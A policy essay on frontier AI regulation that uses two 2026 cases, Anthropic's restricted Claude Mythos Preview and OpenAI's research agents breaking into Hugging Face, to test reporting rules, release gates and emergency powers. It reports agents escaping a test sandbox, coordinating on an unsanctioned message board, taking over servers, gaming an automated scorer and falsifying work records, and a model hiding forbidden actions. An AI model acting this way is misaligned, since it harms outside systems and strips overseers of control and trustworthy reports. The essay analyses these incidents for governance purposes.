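Two events in 2026 provide real dates for testing the rules. In the first, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public before anyone reported serious harm. In the second, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic saw signs during training that the model would be very capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and tests, this worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before giving an early version to staff across the company. The review looked for misalignment, because Anthropic wanted some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. The model passed, and internal use began on February 24, 2026, the same day Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause.

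Anthropic's staff came to use the model heavily. The company's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists research, model training and security work among the model's uses, some without frequent human involvement. While developing the model, Anthropic also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security procedures. It found some oversights late in testing and acknowledges that they could have led it to underestimate the model. A one-day review can stop an obviously dangerous model, but it is unlikely to reveal mistakes in the tests.

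Anthropic announced the model 42 days after internal use began, on April 7. It gave access only to partners that maintain important software, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. Outside testers, including government organisations, had already examined the model. On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The partners therefore had 63 days to look for flaws before the public could use a comparable model.

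Epoch AI estimated the size of the jump by combining about fifteen hacking tests into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. In the earlier safety buffer example, where capability grows by one point a month, that would be a jump of about 7 points, but the company had allowed for only 2.

Most of those tests measure whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI was less sure how much better Mythos Preview had become at finding flaws. The number of publicly recorded flaws rose after Anthropic's partners began using the model, but so did spending on the search. If the partners had found four times as many flaws with three times the money, for example, they would have found only a third more per dollar. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, adds that there is no good test of a model's ability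 to find serious new flaws in important software, which was the skill that worried people most.

British tests suggest that Mythos Preview was a real but limited advance. UK AISI called it a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's summary, it was the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated network attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. But the networks were small and weakly defended, and nobody was trying to stop the attack.

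People disagree about the jump partly because they are comparing different things. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, reports Naam's finding that the model broke Anthropic's own trend in general capability but only moved the company from behind OpenAI to narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research questions whether that analysis is meaningful. Epoch AI looked at hacking alone and found that both Mythos and OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol were far above the earlier trend. Hacking ability could therefore have jumped even if the industry's general progress was close to normal.

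Anthropic states in a footnote that its scaling policy did not require it to restrict the model. The policy had no threshold for hacking, so Anthropic could have offered the model to everyone on April 7 and still complied. Because Anthropic restricted the model voluntarily, the case does not show what any rule would have forced a less careful company to do.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had been measuring how well its models could hack. It had reduced the models' safeguards to see their full ability and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

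OpenAI gives the main dates in the technical report it published on August 26. The agents gained internet access on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. They ran code on 41 parts of Hugging Face's production server system and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, then announced it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

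OpenAI discovered its connection to the attack through a different problem. On July 19 an alert led staff to agents that were gaining control of some of OpenAI's own systems. On July 20, nine days after the Hugging Face break-in began, OpenAI traced it to its models and told Hugging Face, which had noticed the break-in first. OpenAI informed the public on July 21.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research then spent a total of six days at OpenAI to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI had first suggested that the agents wanted the answers to their test, but the investigators concluded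 that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat.

The investigators had unusually good access, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning. But OpenAI set the dates and questions they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They also had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. Their scope excluded the training runs in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems after July 13 and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. So the main public evidence about the early warnings is OpenAI's own account.

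### Three warnings before the attack

By that account, around May 26 an internal team noticed an agent using a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal server. They took the server offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and the hacking tests resumed on July 7. The leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communication.

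SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. The table shows when a notice would have been due if a law had covered such warnings.

| What OpenAI learned | Date | Notice due within 72 hours | Notice due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent is using a message board, and there are cases of forbidden internet access | About May 26 | May 29 | June 10 |
| An alert leads to a hacking test | June 27 | June 30 | July 12 |
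| Agents have taken control of an internal server | July 5 | July 8 | July 20 |
| OpenAI's agents were behind the Hugging Face attack | July 20 | July 23 | August 4 |

Under a 15-day deadline, only the May warning would have had to reach the state before the break-in began on July 11, while all three would have under a 72-hour deadline. A shorter deadline would therefore have mattered much more here than for the false murder tip in Philadelphia, where almost all of the delay came before the discovery.

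This assumes that OpenAI would have recognised the warnings as reportable. Someone who doesn't think a test needs to stop is unlikely to write to the state about it. A clear duty to report any escape from a test environment might have helped indirectly, because the decision would probably have gone to someone more senior. Officials could have done little with the notice, because they had no power to halt a test and would have had 11 days after a notice on June 30, or three after one on July 8.

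OpenAI acted much faster once it understood what had happened. It stopped the evaluation on July 20, reported by July 23 that it had shut down work with that family of models, and stopped all training and use of the main model on July 25. Even so, staff found another copy from the same family and shut it down on July 29. OpenAI also reports that the monitoring it uses for its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, but it had not switched that monitoring on for the test.

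### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The state accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

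Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. It points to the technical and independent reports it has published and to its stronger safeguards.

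OpenAI's own timeline partly supports the claim that the attack was foreseeable. When the company resumed the tests on July 7, it had known for about six weeks that an agent had reached the internet without permission. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Its reply about other companies is partly right, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have all had models break into outside systems during tests, but the problem being more common doesn't make it less foreseeable.

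The two sides also disagree about who discovered the attack. The complaint says OpenAI itself claimed to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI's technical report attributes the discovery to an internal alert, after which the two companies exchanged and matched their evidence. The difference matters for any deadline that starts at discovery and for judging whether OpenAI's monitoring worked.

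The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The cited laws cover businesses of every kind, and the attorney general could use them to seek a court order after the attack. Under its own reading of SB 53, the state was not even entitled to an incident report.

### Each rule applied to both cases

The next table includes rules that were not in force, to show how they would have applied. "I" marks an answer that depends on interpretation, and "F" marks one that depends on facts that are not public.

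| Rule | Mythos Preview | Hugging Face break-in | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report on 2026, written in a month | January 31, 2027 | January 31, 2027 | None |
| Quarterly summary under SB 53 | March 31 (I, F) | June 30 for the early warnings; September 30 for the attack (I, F) | None |
| Incident report under SB 53 | Probably not due (I) | Not due, according to the state; on another reading, August 4 (I) | None under SB 53; the state can sue under other laws |
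| Review after release | From April 7 by partners; from June 9 by the public, for a model of the same class | Never, for the main model | The company can withdraw a hosted model |
| Mandatory release gate with a 30-day review | March 26, if Anthropic had applied on February 24 (I) | Never, for the main model | An official can refuse release |
| Mandatory internal-use gate | Before February 24 | Before staff used the model, unless the rule exempted small groups (I) | An official can refuse use or set conditions |
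| If-then commitment | Biological safeguards applied from the start of the limited release; no threshold for hacking | Before the test, if OpenAI had already classed the model as Critical (I, F) | The company can stop its own work |

The quarterly summary was the only report to the state that could have revealed Mythos Preview before its announcement on April 7. If Anthropic sent summaries at the end of each calendar quarter, one was due on March 31. But the 24-hour review looked for possible damage to Anthropic's systems, and the company could reasonably argue that this was not an assessment of catastrophic risk. A danger from outside hackers would not have belonged in a summary on internal use either. Anthropic's next regular Risk Report came out on August 14, 171 days after internal use began. The company's separate analysis of the model came out on the day of the announcement, so it gave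 outsiders no advance notice.

Periodic reporting did better in one respect before the Hugging Face attack. METR had warned of small rogue deployments in a company-wide assessment that covered OpenAI and came out 53 days before the attack. The Decoder notes that METR had also documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. The warning described the kind of failure to expect well, but it didn't identify which model would fail or when. OpenAI had reason to improve the test environment, and enough time to do it.

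### Why neither case clearly required an incident report

Anthropic found a dangerous skill in Mythos Preview, but finding a skill is not an incident under SB 53. Some of the model's behaviour came closer to the definition. Anthropic reports that earlier versions took actions they were not allowed to take and, in rare cases, tried to hide them. If this happened in ordinary internal use, the company would have had to consider whether it was deception that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Anthropic assessed its own model and concluded that the behaviour did not significantly raise the risk of serious harm, which would mean it had nothing to report.

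Another episode looks similar but is easier to classify. A researcher asked an early version of a model to break out of an isolated system and send a message, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The model did so, then went further than asked and found a way to reach the wider internet. The researcher had set up the test to provoke an escape, so the law's exception for evaluations probably applies to at least the escape and message the researcher requested.

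The Hugging Face attack did much more harm, but nobody has reported an injury or damage near $1 billion, so the remaining question is whether the provision on deception applies. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the exception covers evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. Wijk and colleagues found that agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work, and that about 7% of the evaluated transcripts contained small falsified passages. But the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, and seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. A lawyer could argue either way about whether this was deception "against" the developer.

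If it was, OpenAI had until August 4 to tell the state, counting from July 20. It told the public two weeks before that deadline. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. A broader definition would therefore have given the state little new information about the attack itself, but it would have been more useful for the earlier warnings, which OpenAI did not make public until after the attack.

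### Gates and commitments

A release gate would have been fast enough for Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had applied on February 24 and officials had taken 30 days, they would have decided by March 26, before the company was ready to announce the model. They could have refused a general release and allowed the partners to use the model. Anthropic did this anyway, so the gate would have changed little unless officials had also wanted to stop the partners. It would have mattered more if the developer had planned to sell the model to everyone. The United States had no such gate, and President Trump's order on voluntary reviews came eight weeks after the announcement.

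The same gate would not have applied to the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI had no plans to release it. Even a gate before internal use might have missed the model, because few OpenAI staff used it and a rule with a minimum number of users could have excluded it. The trouble had also begun in May, during training.

A stricter gate would have required tests of the model's hacking ability, and OpenAI was running such a test when the agents escaped. To prevent the attack, an official would have had to inspect the test environment as well as the results. Before the first agent started, the official would have had to approve the environment's isolation, its monitoring and the procedure for stopping a test. The official would probably have had reason to object in early July, when agents had just taken over a server in that environment.

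If-then commitments give the most mixed result. For biological and chemical weapons, the commitment worked much as intended with Mythos Preview. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It applied filters and other protections anyway, and could do so without delay because it had already built them for earlier models. The same policy set no requirements for hacking, the field in which the model had improved most suddenly.

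OpenAI's framework covered hacking, but it required safeguards during development only for models at its Critical level. On July 28 OpenAI wrote that it would review the incident under the framework after completing its investigation. Astra later became the first model that OpenAI found to be Critical, which implies that OpenAI had not classified the research model as Critical before the attack and that the requirement did not apply.

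Whether OpenAI should have known better depends on what its earlier tests had shown. The attack itself is the strongest public evidence that the model could break into a well-protected company without human help. A commitment with a wide buffer would have required strict isolation earlier, while OpenAI was still unsure whether the model could do this. OpenAI took that approach with Astra in August, less than a month after the attack.

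How OpenAI's threshold would have applied to Mythos Preview is also uncertain. Anthropic reports that the model could, on its own, find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, which resembles OpenAI's definition of Critical. The British tests, which used weakly defended networks, are less conclusive. Two companies could test the same model against the same written threshold and still reach different decisions.

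### How far the cases generalise

The Hugging Face attack is enough to disprove the claims that a model is harmless to outsiders until its release and that a company will always notice quickly when its agents escape. But one case is weak evidence of how often such attacks happen. Suppose companies used 40 comparable research models in 2026 and one of them attacked an outside company. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 13%, and a regulator would want quite different rules at 0.1% than at 13%.

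The cases are also not a random sample. The public knows about Mythos Preview because Anthropic chose to announce it, and about the break-in because Hugging Face noticed. If OpenAI did lose control of its agents more than 80 times, the break-in was the most visible of many incidents, and a rule that would have caught it might have missed most of the others. A company that trained a similar model and kept quiet would not appear in the evidence.

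Both cases concern hacking, where a company can measure a model's skill within days and defenders can fix the flaws it finds. If a model suddenly became able to help make a pathogen, defenders would have fewer remedies, and the ability would probably not cause an obvious failure in a test. Restricting the model to trusted partners for two months would also help less, because nobody can fix people's vulnerability to a pathogen in that time.

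According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents like these systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. With a shared log, regulators could see how many escapes ended harmlessly and which safeguards stopped them. They could then compare rules using more than these two cases, whose details come mostly from the companies that built the models.

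## The argument for relying on reports first, premise by premise

Most serious advocates of light rules accept that frontier models can be dangerous, but they disagree with their critics about what to do while so little is known about the danger. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may entrench policies that don't work, because AI changes so quickly, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. They favour an approach called "trust but verify", which comes from the expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government checks their claims. Stricter rules can follow once officials know what to put in them.

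Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and has since joined OpenAI, makes a related case in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay from June 2026. His emphasis has changed over time. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, he said his big concern about governing AI was locking in a bad arrangement. Ball (2025) and a co-author proposed regulating large developers as companies, rather than models or their uses. By June 2026 he thought that even a thorough safety framework was not enough and wanted government-licensed private auditors to check what companies do, though he had first suggested such bodies 18 months earlier. He also regretted not arguing more forcefully, while in the White House, against people who played down the risks. He still opposes making companies get approval for each release.

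The argument for relying on reports has five premises:

1. Legislators know too little to write good binding rules.
2. Reporting produces the missing evidence.
3. The evidence arrives in time.
4. Governments can act quickly once they have it.
5. The first harms will be small enough to learn from.

The first two premises support requiring reports, and the other three support the view that reports are enough for now. Sudden capabilities mainly cast doubt on the last three.

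### Legislators know too little to write good binding rules

Ball argues that nobody can work out good safety standards by thought alone, just as nobody could have designed the cybersecurity industry when software was new. For example, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with very restrictive safeguards, and Ball thinks large-scale use would have shown the company which ones it could relax without making the model less safe. He also thought a federal standard written in June might be irrelevant by September. Anthropic's experience supports him, since the company revised its threshold for automated research twice within a few months.

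But some useful rules require little knowledge of what models will be able to do. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) describes himself as cautious about new regulation and thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely. Yet he considers much of training-environment security basic hygiene, and would support requiring companies to monitor for unauthorised activity by AI agents. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model used a network misconfiguration to gain limited access to the internet. A rule requiring proper isolation would have covered that model regardless of its capabilities.

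Advocates of light rules can accept this, and some do. The premise is therefore convincing for detailed capability thresholds but much less so for basic containment. Sudden capabilities slightly strengthen the premise for thresholds, because a legislature surprised by the hacking skills that appeared in April would probably have written the wrong thresholds in March.

### Reporting produces the missing evidence

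Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, argues that reporting duties and whistleblower protections improve security without significantly harming innovation. They also give agencies practice in handling sensitive information before an emergency. Reports can provide substantial evidence. In its August Risk Report, for example, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its own safeguards.

But companies may report too little. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* gives two examples from 2026. OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations complained that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased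 models.

Legislators could fix much of this without abandoning reporting. The Institute for Law & AI attributes OpenAI's silence at least partly to uncertainty about what the European duty covers, and recommends a broader reading and stronger incentives to report voluntarily. Auditors could check the reports, though they may have conflicts of interest. Lorica recalls that before the financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top grades to shaky mortgage securities while collecting fees from the banks they rated. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards.

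The sudden appearance of a capability only slightly weakens this premise. Officials can still use a report that arrives seven months late to write the next rule, even though it is too late to help restrain the model it describes.

### The evidence arrives in time

The advocates' best example is Anthropic's early announcement of Mythos Preview, but it was voluntary. Under the reporting schedules described earlier, California officials could wait almost six months to learn of a new capability, and readers of Anthropic's Risk Reports could wait about seven.

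Ball suggests that auditors could use AI to examine companies continuously. This could nearly eliminate the delay between a test result and an outsider seeing it, but it would help much less with a capability that nobody has found.

Part of the disagreement is over what the evidence must arrive in time to do. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want it to inform future policy, for which a delay of a few months matters little. Suppose a capability appears in January, a report reaches officials in July, and legislators use it in a law they pass the following April. The report has informed policy, as its advocates promised, but the original model has gone unrestrained for 15 months. The premise is reasonable if reports are meant to improve the next law, but it is often false if they are meant to stop a particular model.

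### Governments can act quickly once they have it

The response to Mythos Preview is a good test of this premise because the evidence was public and hard to ignore. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the White House, which had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI.

| Event in 2026 | Date | Days since the Mythos announcement |
|---|---|---|
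| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | April 7 | 0 |
| President Trump signs the order on voluntary reviews | June 2 | 56 |
| The Commerce Department restricts Mythos and Fable | June 12 | 66 |
| The department lifts the restrictions | June 30 | 84 |
| Members of Congress introduce the FRONTIER Act | July 23 | 107 |
| The White House says its review framework is complete | August 3 | 118 |
| Three representatives publish an outline of the SAFE AI Act | November 19 | 226 |

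The first federal order took eight weeks and did not restrain any model. According to the Hoover Institution, the president had withdrawn a more ambitious draft, and the final order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of tasks that models can complete grows by more than 40% in eight weeks. Open-weight models tend to trail closed ones by four months, about twice as long as the order took.

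The Commerce Department acted much faster, three days after Anthropic launched Fable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could have access to Mythos and Fable. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone. The department lifted the controls after 18 days, once the company had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

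Officials moved this fast by skipping most of the usual process. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog describes a secret letter, sent without warning, that in effect withdrew a technology worldwide. According to the essay, it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreign user's prompt. S&P Global (2026) reports that no other agencies reviewed the decision, and that the official in charge of export controls told Congress no such review was required.

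Ball complained that companies could not find out how to get a model approved, and predicted that officials would refuse every general release until they had a safety standard. Officials lifted the controls on Fable four days after the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) republished his essay. They were more flexible than he expected, but still had not published a standard that other companies could follow.

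New legislation takes much longer. The FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on LessWrong, calls fast for Congress. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Most measures in the SAFE proposal would take effect only 18 months after it became law. If that happened on March 1, 2027, they would begin in September 2028, almost 29 months after the Mythos announcement.

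During the debate over SB 1047, Transformer, an AI policy publication, warned that legislation might take 24 months after a model crossed a dangerous threshold. If task lengths doubled every 3.6 months, they would grow about 100-fold in that time.

Governments can therefore stop a hosted model within days if they already have a suitable power and want to use it, but they are slow when they first have to pass a law or write a technical standard. Information alone does not make them act. Ball recalls that a draft order leaked in late 2025 called catastrophic risk from AI a "purely speculative suspicion". Officials who hold that view will probably not respond to a worrying summary from a company. A vivid demonstration may change their minds, as Mythos Preview did.

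### The first harms will be small enough to learn from

The break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence for this premise. Nobody has reported an injury, yet it changed the political debate within days. On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part, members of Congress unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The break-in also helped persuade OpenAI to restrict Astra.

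Other first harms might be too large to treat as lessons. A contagious pathogen is the clearest example. Transformer points out that if policy has to wait for evidence of catastrophes, people have to suffer one before they can act to prevent the next. It quotes Newsom saying that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

It matters most that first harms are small when the other safeguards have failed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that evidence arrives in time for 60% of dangerous capabilities, and officials act in time on half of those. They then restrain 30% of the capabilities before any harm, and the other 70% cause harm first. If one in ten of those first harms is a catastrophe, each new dangerous capability has a 7% chance of causing a catastrophe. If there are ten such capabilities and their outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 52%. So it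 is not enough for first harms to be small most of the time.

Advocates can reply that the rules need not be equally light for every danger. Ball wants rigorous safeguards on models as part of a large effort against biological threats, which would also include screening orders for synthetic DNA. This reply is sensible, but advocates who make it accept that some dangers require protection before anyone has learned from an incident, so the remaining dispute is about which dangers those are.

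### The case for binding rules, and their costs

The organisations behind the September letter think the time for relying mainly on reports has passed. They include Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, so the coalition extends well beyond AI safety groups. Citing the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, they ask Congress to let the government set enforceable safety standards, require independent audits and leave states free to go further. They argue that when transparency is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose.

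Their strongest point about sudden capabilities is that if a company must have safeguards in place before it finds a dangerous capability, nobody has to wait for Congress afterwards. But someone has to choose the safeguards and the models they apply to, and those choices can go wrong in several ways.

A rule may target the wrong danger. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that many existing rules target the scale of pretraining just as developers are finding other ways to improve models. Ball adds that training becomes more efficient, so a fixed threshold for computing power soon misses capabilities it once covered. Suppose a dangerous capability first takes 2 × 10^26 operations to produce, and a year later takes a third as many. A developer could then produce it with about 7 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold in the state laws.

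Definitions pose a similar problem. Lorica asks whether a ban on self-improving AI would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) argues more generally that a rule should target the point where a risk arises, rather than AI in general.

Regulating the company instead of each model avoids some of these problems. A company-wide rule can cover internal use, and it would still work if developers began to update a model's weights daily or give each user a different version. But someone would still have to decide what counts as dangerous, and even a small company may build a dangerous model.

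Early rules can also become hard to change. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, which promotes independent verifiers, says in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that trying to write perfect rules and freeze them will not work. But light laws can be just as hard to change. Hashim criticises Anthropic's leaked draft bill because it would never have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. It would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. A law's flexibility therefore depends less on how strict it is than on whether an agency can revise it. The sponsors of the SAFE proposal say they have designed it to adapt, which will matter a good deal if its standards arrive after 18 months of further progress.

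Binding rules can also block or delay harmless models. Suppose developers submit 100 models a year, two of which are dangerous. If a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will block about seven models, about five of them harmless. Ball notes that companies recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If a company earns its profit evenly over six months, a four-week delay costs it about 15% of that profit. Ball also fears that AI will concentrate power further if only a few powerful organisations can use the model in the meantime.

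These drawbacks have to be weighed against the harm the two dangerous models could do. A wrongly blocked model can usually go on sale after more testing, but nobody can undo a catastrophe. Even Lorica thinks short delays to complete safety tests are a reasonable compromise. He is less convinced by proposals to make companies wait three to nine months after public release before using a model for internal research, because public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to research tools.

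Finally, fixed costs favour large companies. A compliance programme that costs $20 million takes 0.2% of a $10 billion budget but 10% of a $200 million one. Legislators can exempt small developers, as the FRONTIER Act does, but then a small company with a dangerous model escapes the rule. Different rules in each state would add to the cost. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, calls such a patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and wants one federal law instead. The coalition prefers a federal minimum that states can exceed. That would cost companies more but let a state respond to a new danger while Congress is still debating it.

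### Combining reports, thresholds and emergency powers

Reporting and binding rules have different weaknesses, so several writers propose using both. Bullock and Christoph Winter call their version "radical optionality". Under it, governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but gather information, hire experts and prepare to regulate competently later. Bullock points out that the UK's AI Security Institute has ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

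Bullock expects objections from both sides. People who think strict rules are worth the lost innovation will find the proposal too weak, and libertarians will fear that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. He cannot promise that nobody will abuse the powers, but he argues that if the public suddenly demands regulation, companies will be better off with a government that can act competently. The export controls of June 2026 support his argument, because the government imposed them even though it was unprepared.

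His proposal still leaves someone to decide, under pressure, when a danger is serious enough to use the powers. Thresholds set beforehand can settle much of that decision. Transformer suggested a version in which the law requires companies to write and keep if-then commitments but does not specify their contents. That was a reasonable way to start when nobody knew which tests to require. But companies have now shown that they will rewrite such commitments, so an agency that can set and revise the thresholds would be more reliable.

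Suppose a regulator decides in January that any model that completes more than 10% of a set of simulated attacks must stay on isolated computers. On March 1, an auditor inside a company sees a model score 14%. The company has to isolate the model that day, and if it refuses, an official can order it to on March 3. Meanwhile, reports from other companies show that models scoring only 8% have caused trouble, so in June the regulator lowers the threshold to 6%. The threshold lets the regulator restrain the first model without waiting for a report, and the regulator can still use reports to improve the rule for later models.

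| Part of the scheme | Premise it protects | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic and incident reports | Reporting produces the missing evidence | Companies test too little or interpret the duty narrowly |
| Auditors inside the company | The evidence arrives in time | Nobody has found the capability |
| Thresholds and safeguards set beforehand | Governments can act quickly, because the decision is already made | The rule names the wrong danger |
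| Emergency powers | Governments can act quickly, even against a danger no threshold covers | Officials hesitate or misuse the power |
| Regular revision of the thresholds | None directly; it limits the damage when legislators know too little | The agency falls behind or gives in to lobbying |
| Isolation and monitoring for every frontier model | The first harms will be small | The safeguards fail, or someone outside misuses a released model |

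Emergency powers that let officials act faster are much more useful when information reaches them early. In the earlier example with ten dangerous capabilities, suppose these powers let officials act in time on 90% of the timely evidence instead of 50%. The chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 52% to 38%. If auditors also raise the share of capabilities with timely evidence from 60% to 90%, the chance falls to 17%.

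Emergency powers need limits, but some limits make them too slow. Anthropic's leaked draft would have required the Commerce Department to petition a federal court to block a model. The court would have decided every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. Hashim reports that it would also have had to consider the harm of blocking the model to its developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. At the other extreme, the June letter restricted two models immediately, in secret and without a public standard.

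A better arrangement would let an official halt a model immediately, but require written reasons, a prompt hearing and an early expiry date for the order. A company that won its hearing would lose some revenue, but the public would be protected while the court considered the evidence. The official would still need to know that the model was dangerous, so isolation and monitoring have to be in place already to guard against capabilities that nobody has noticed.
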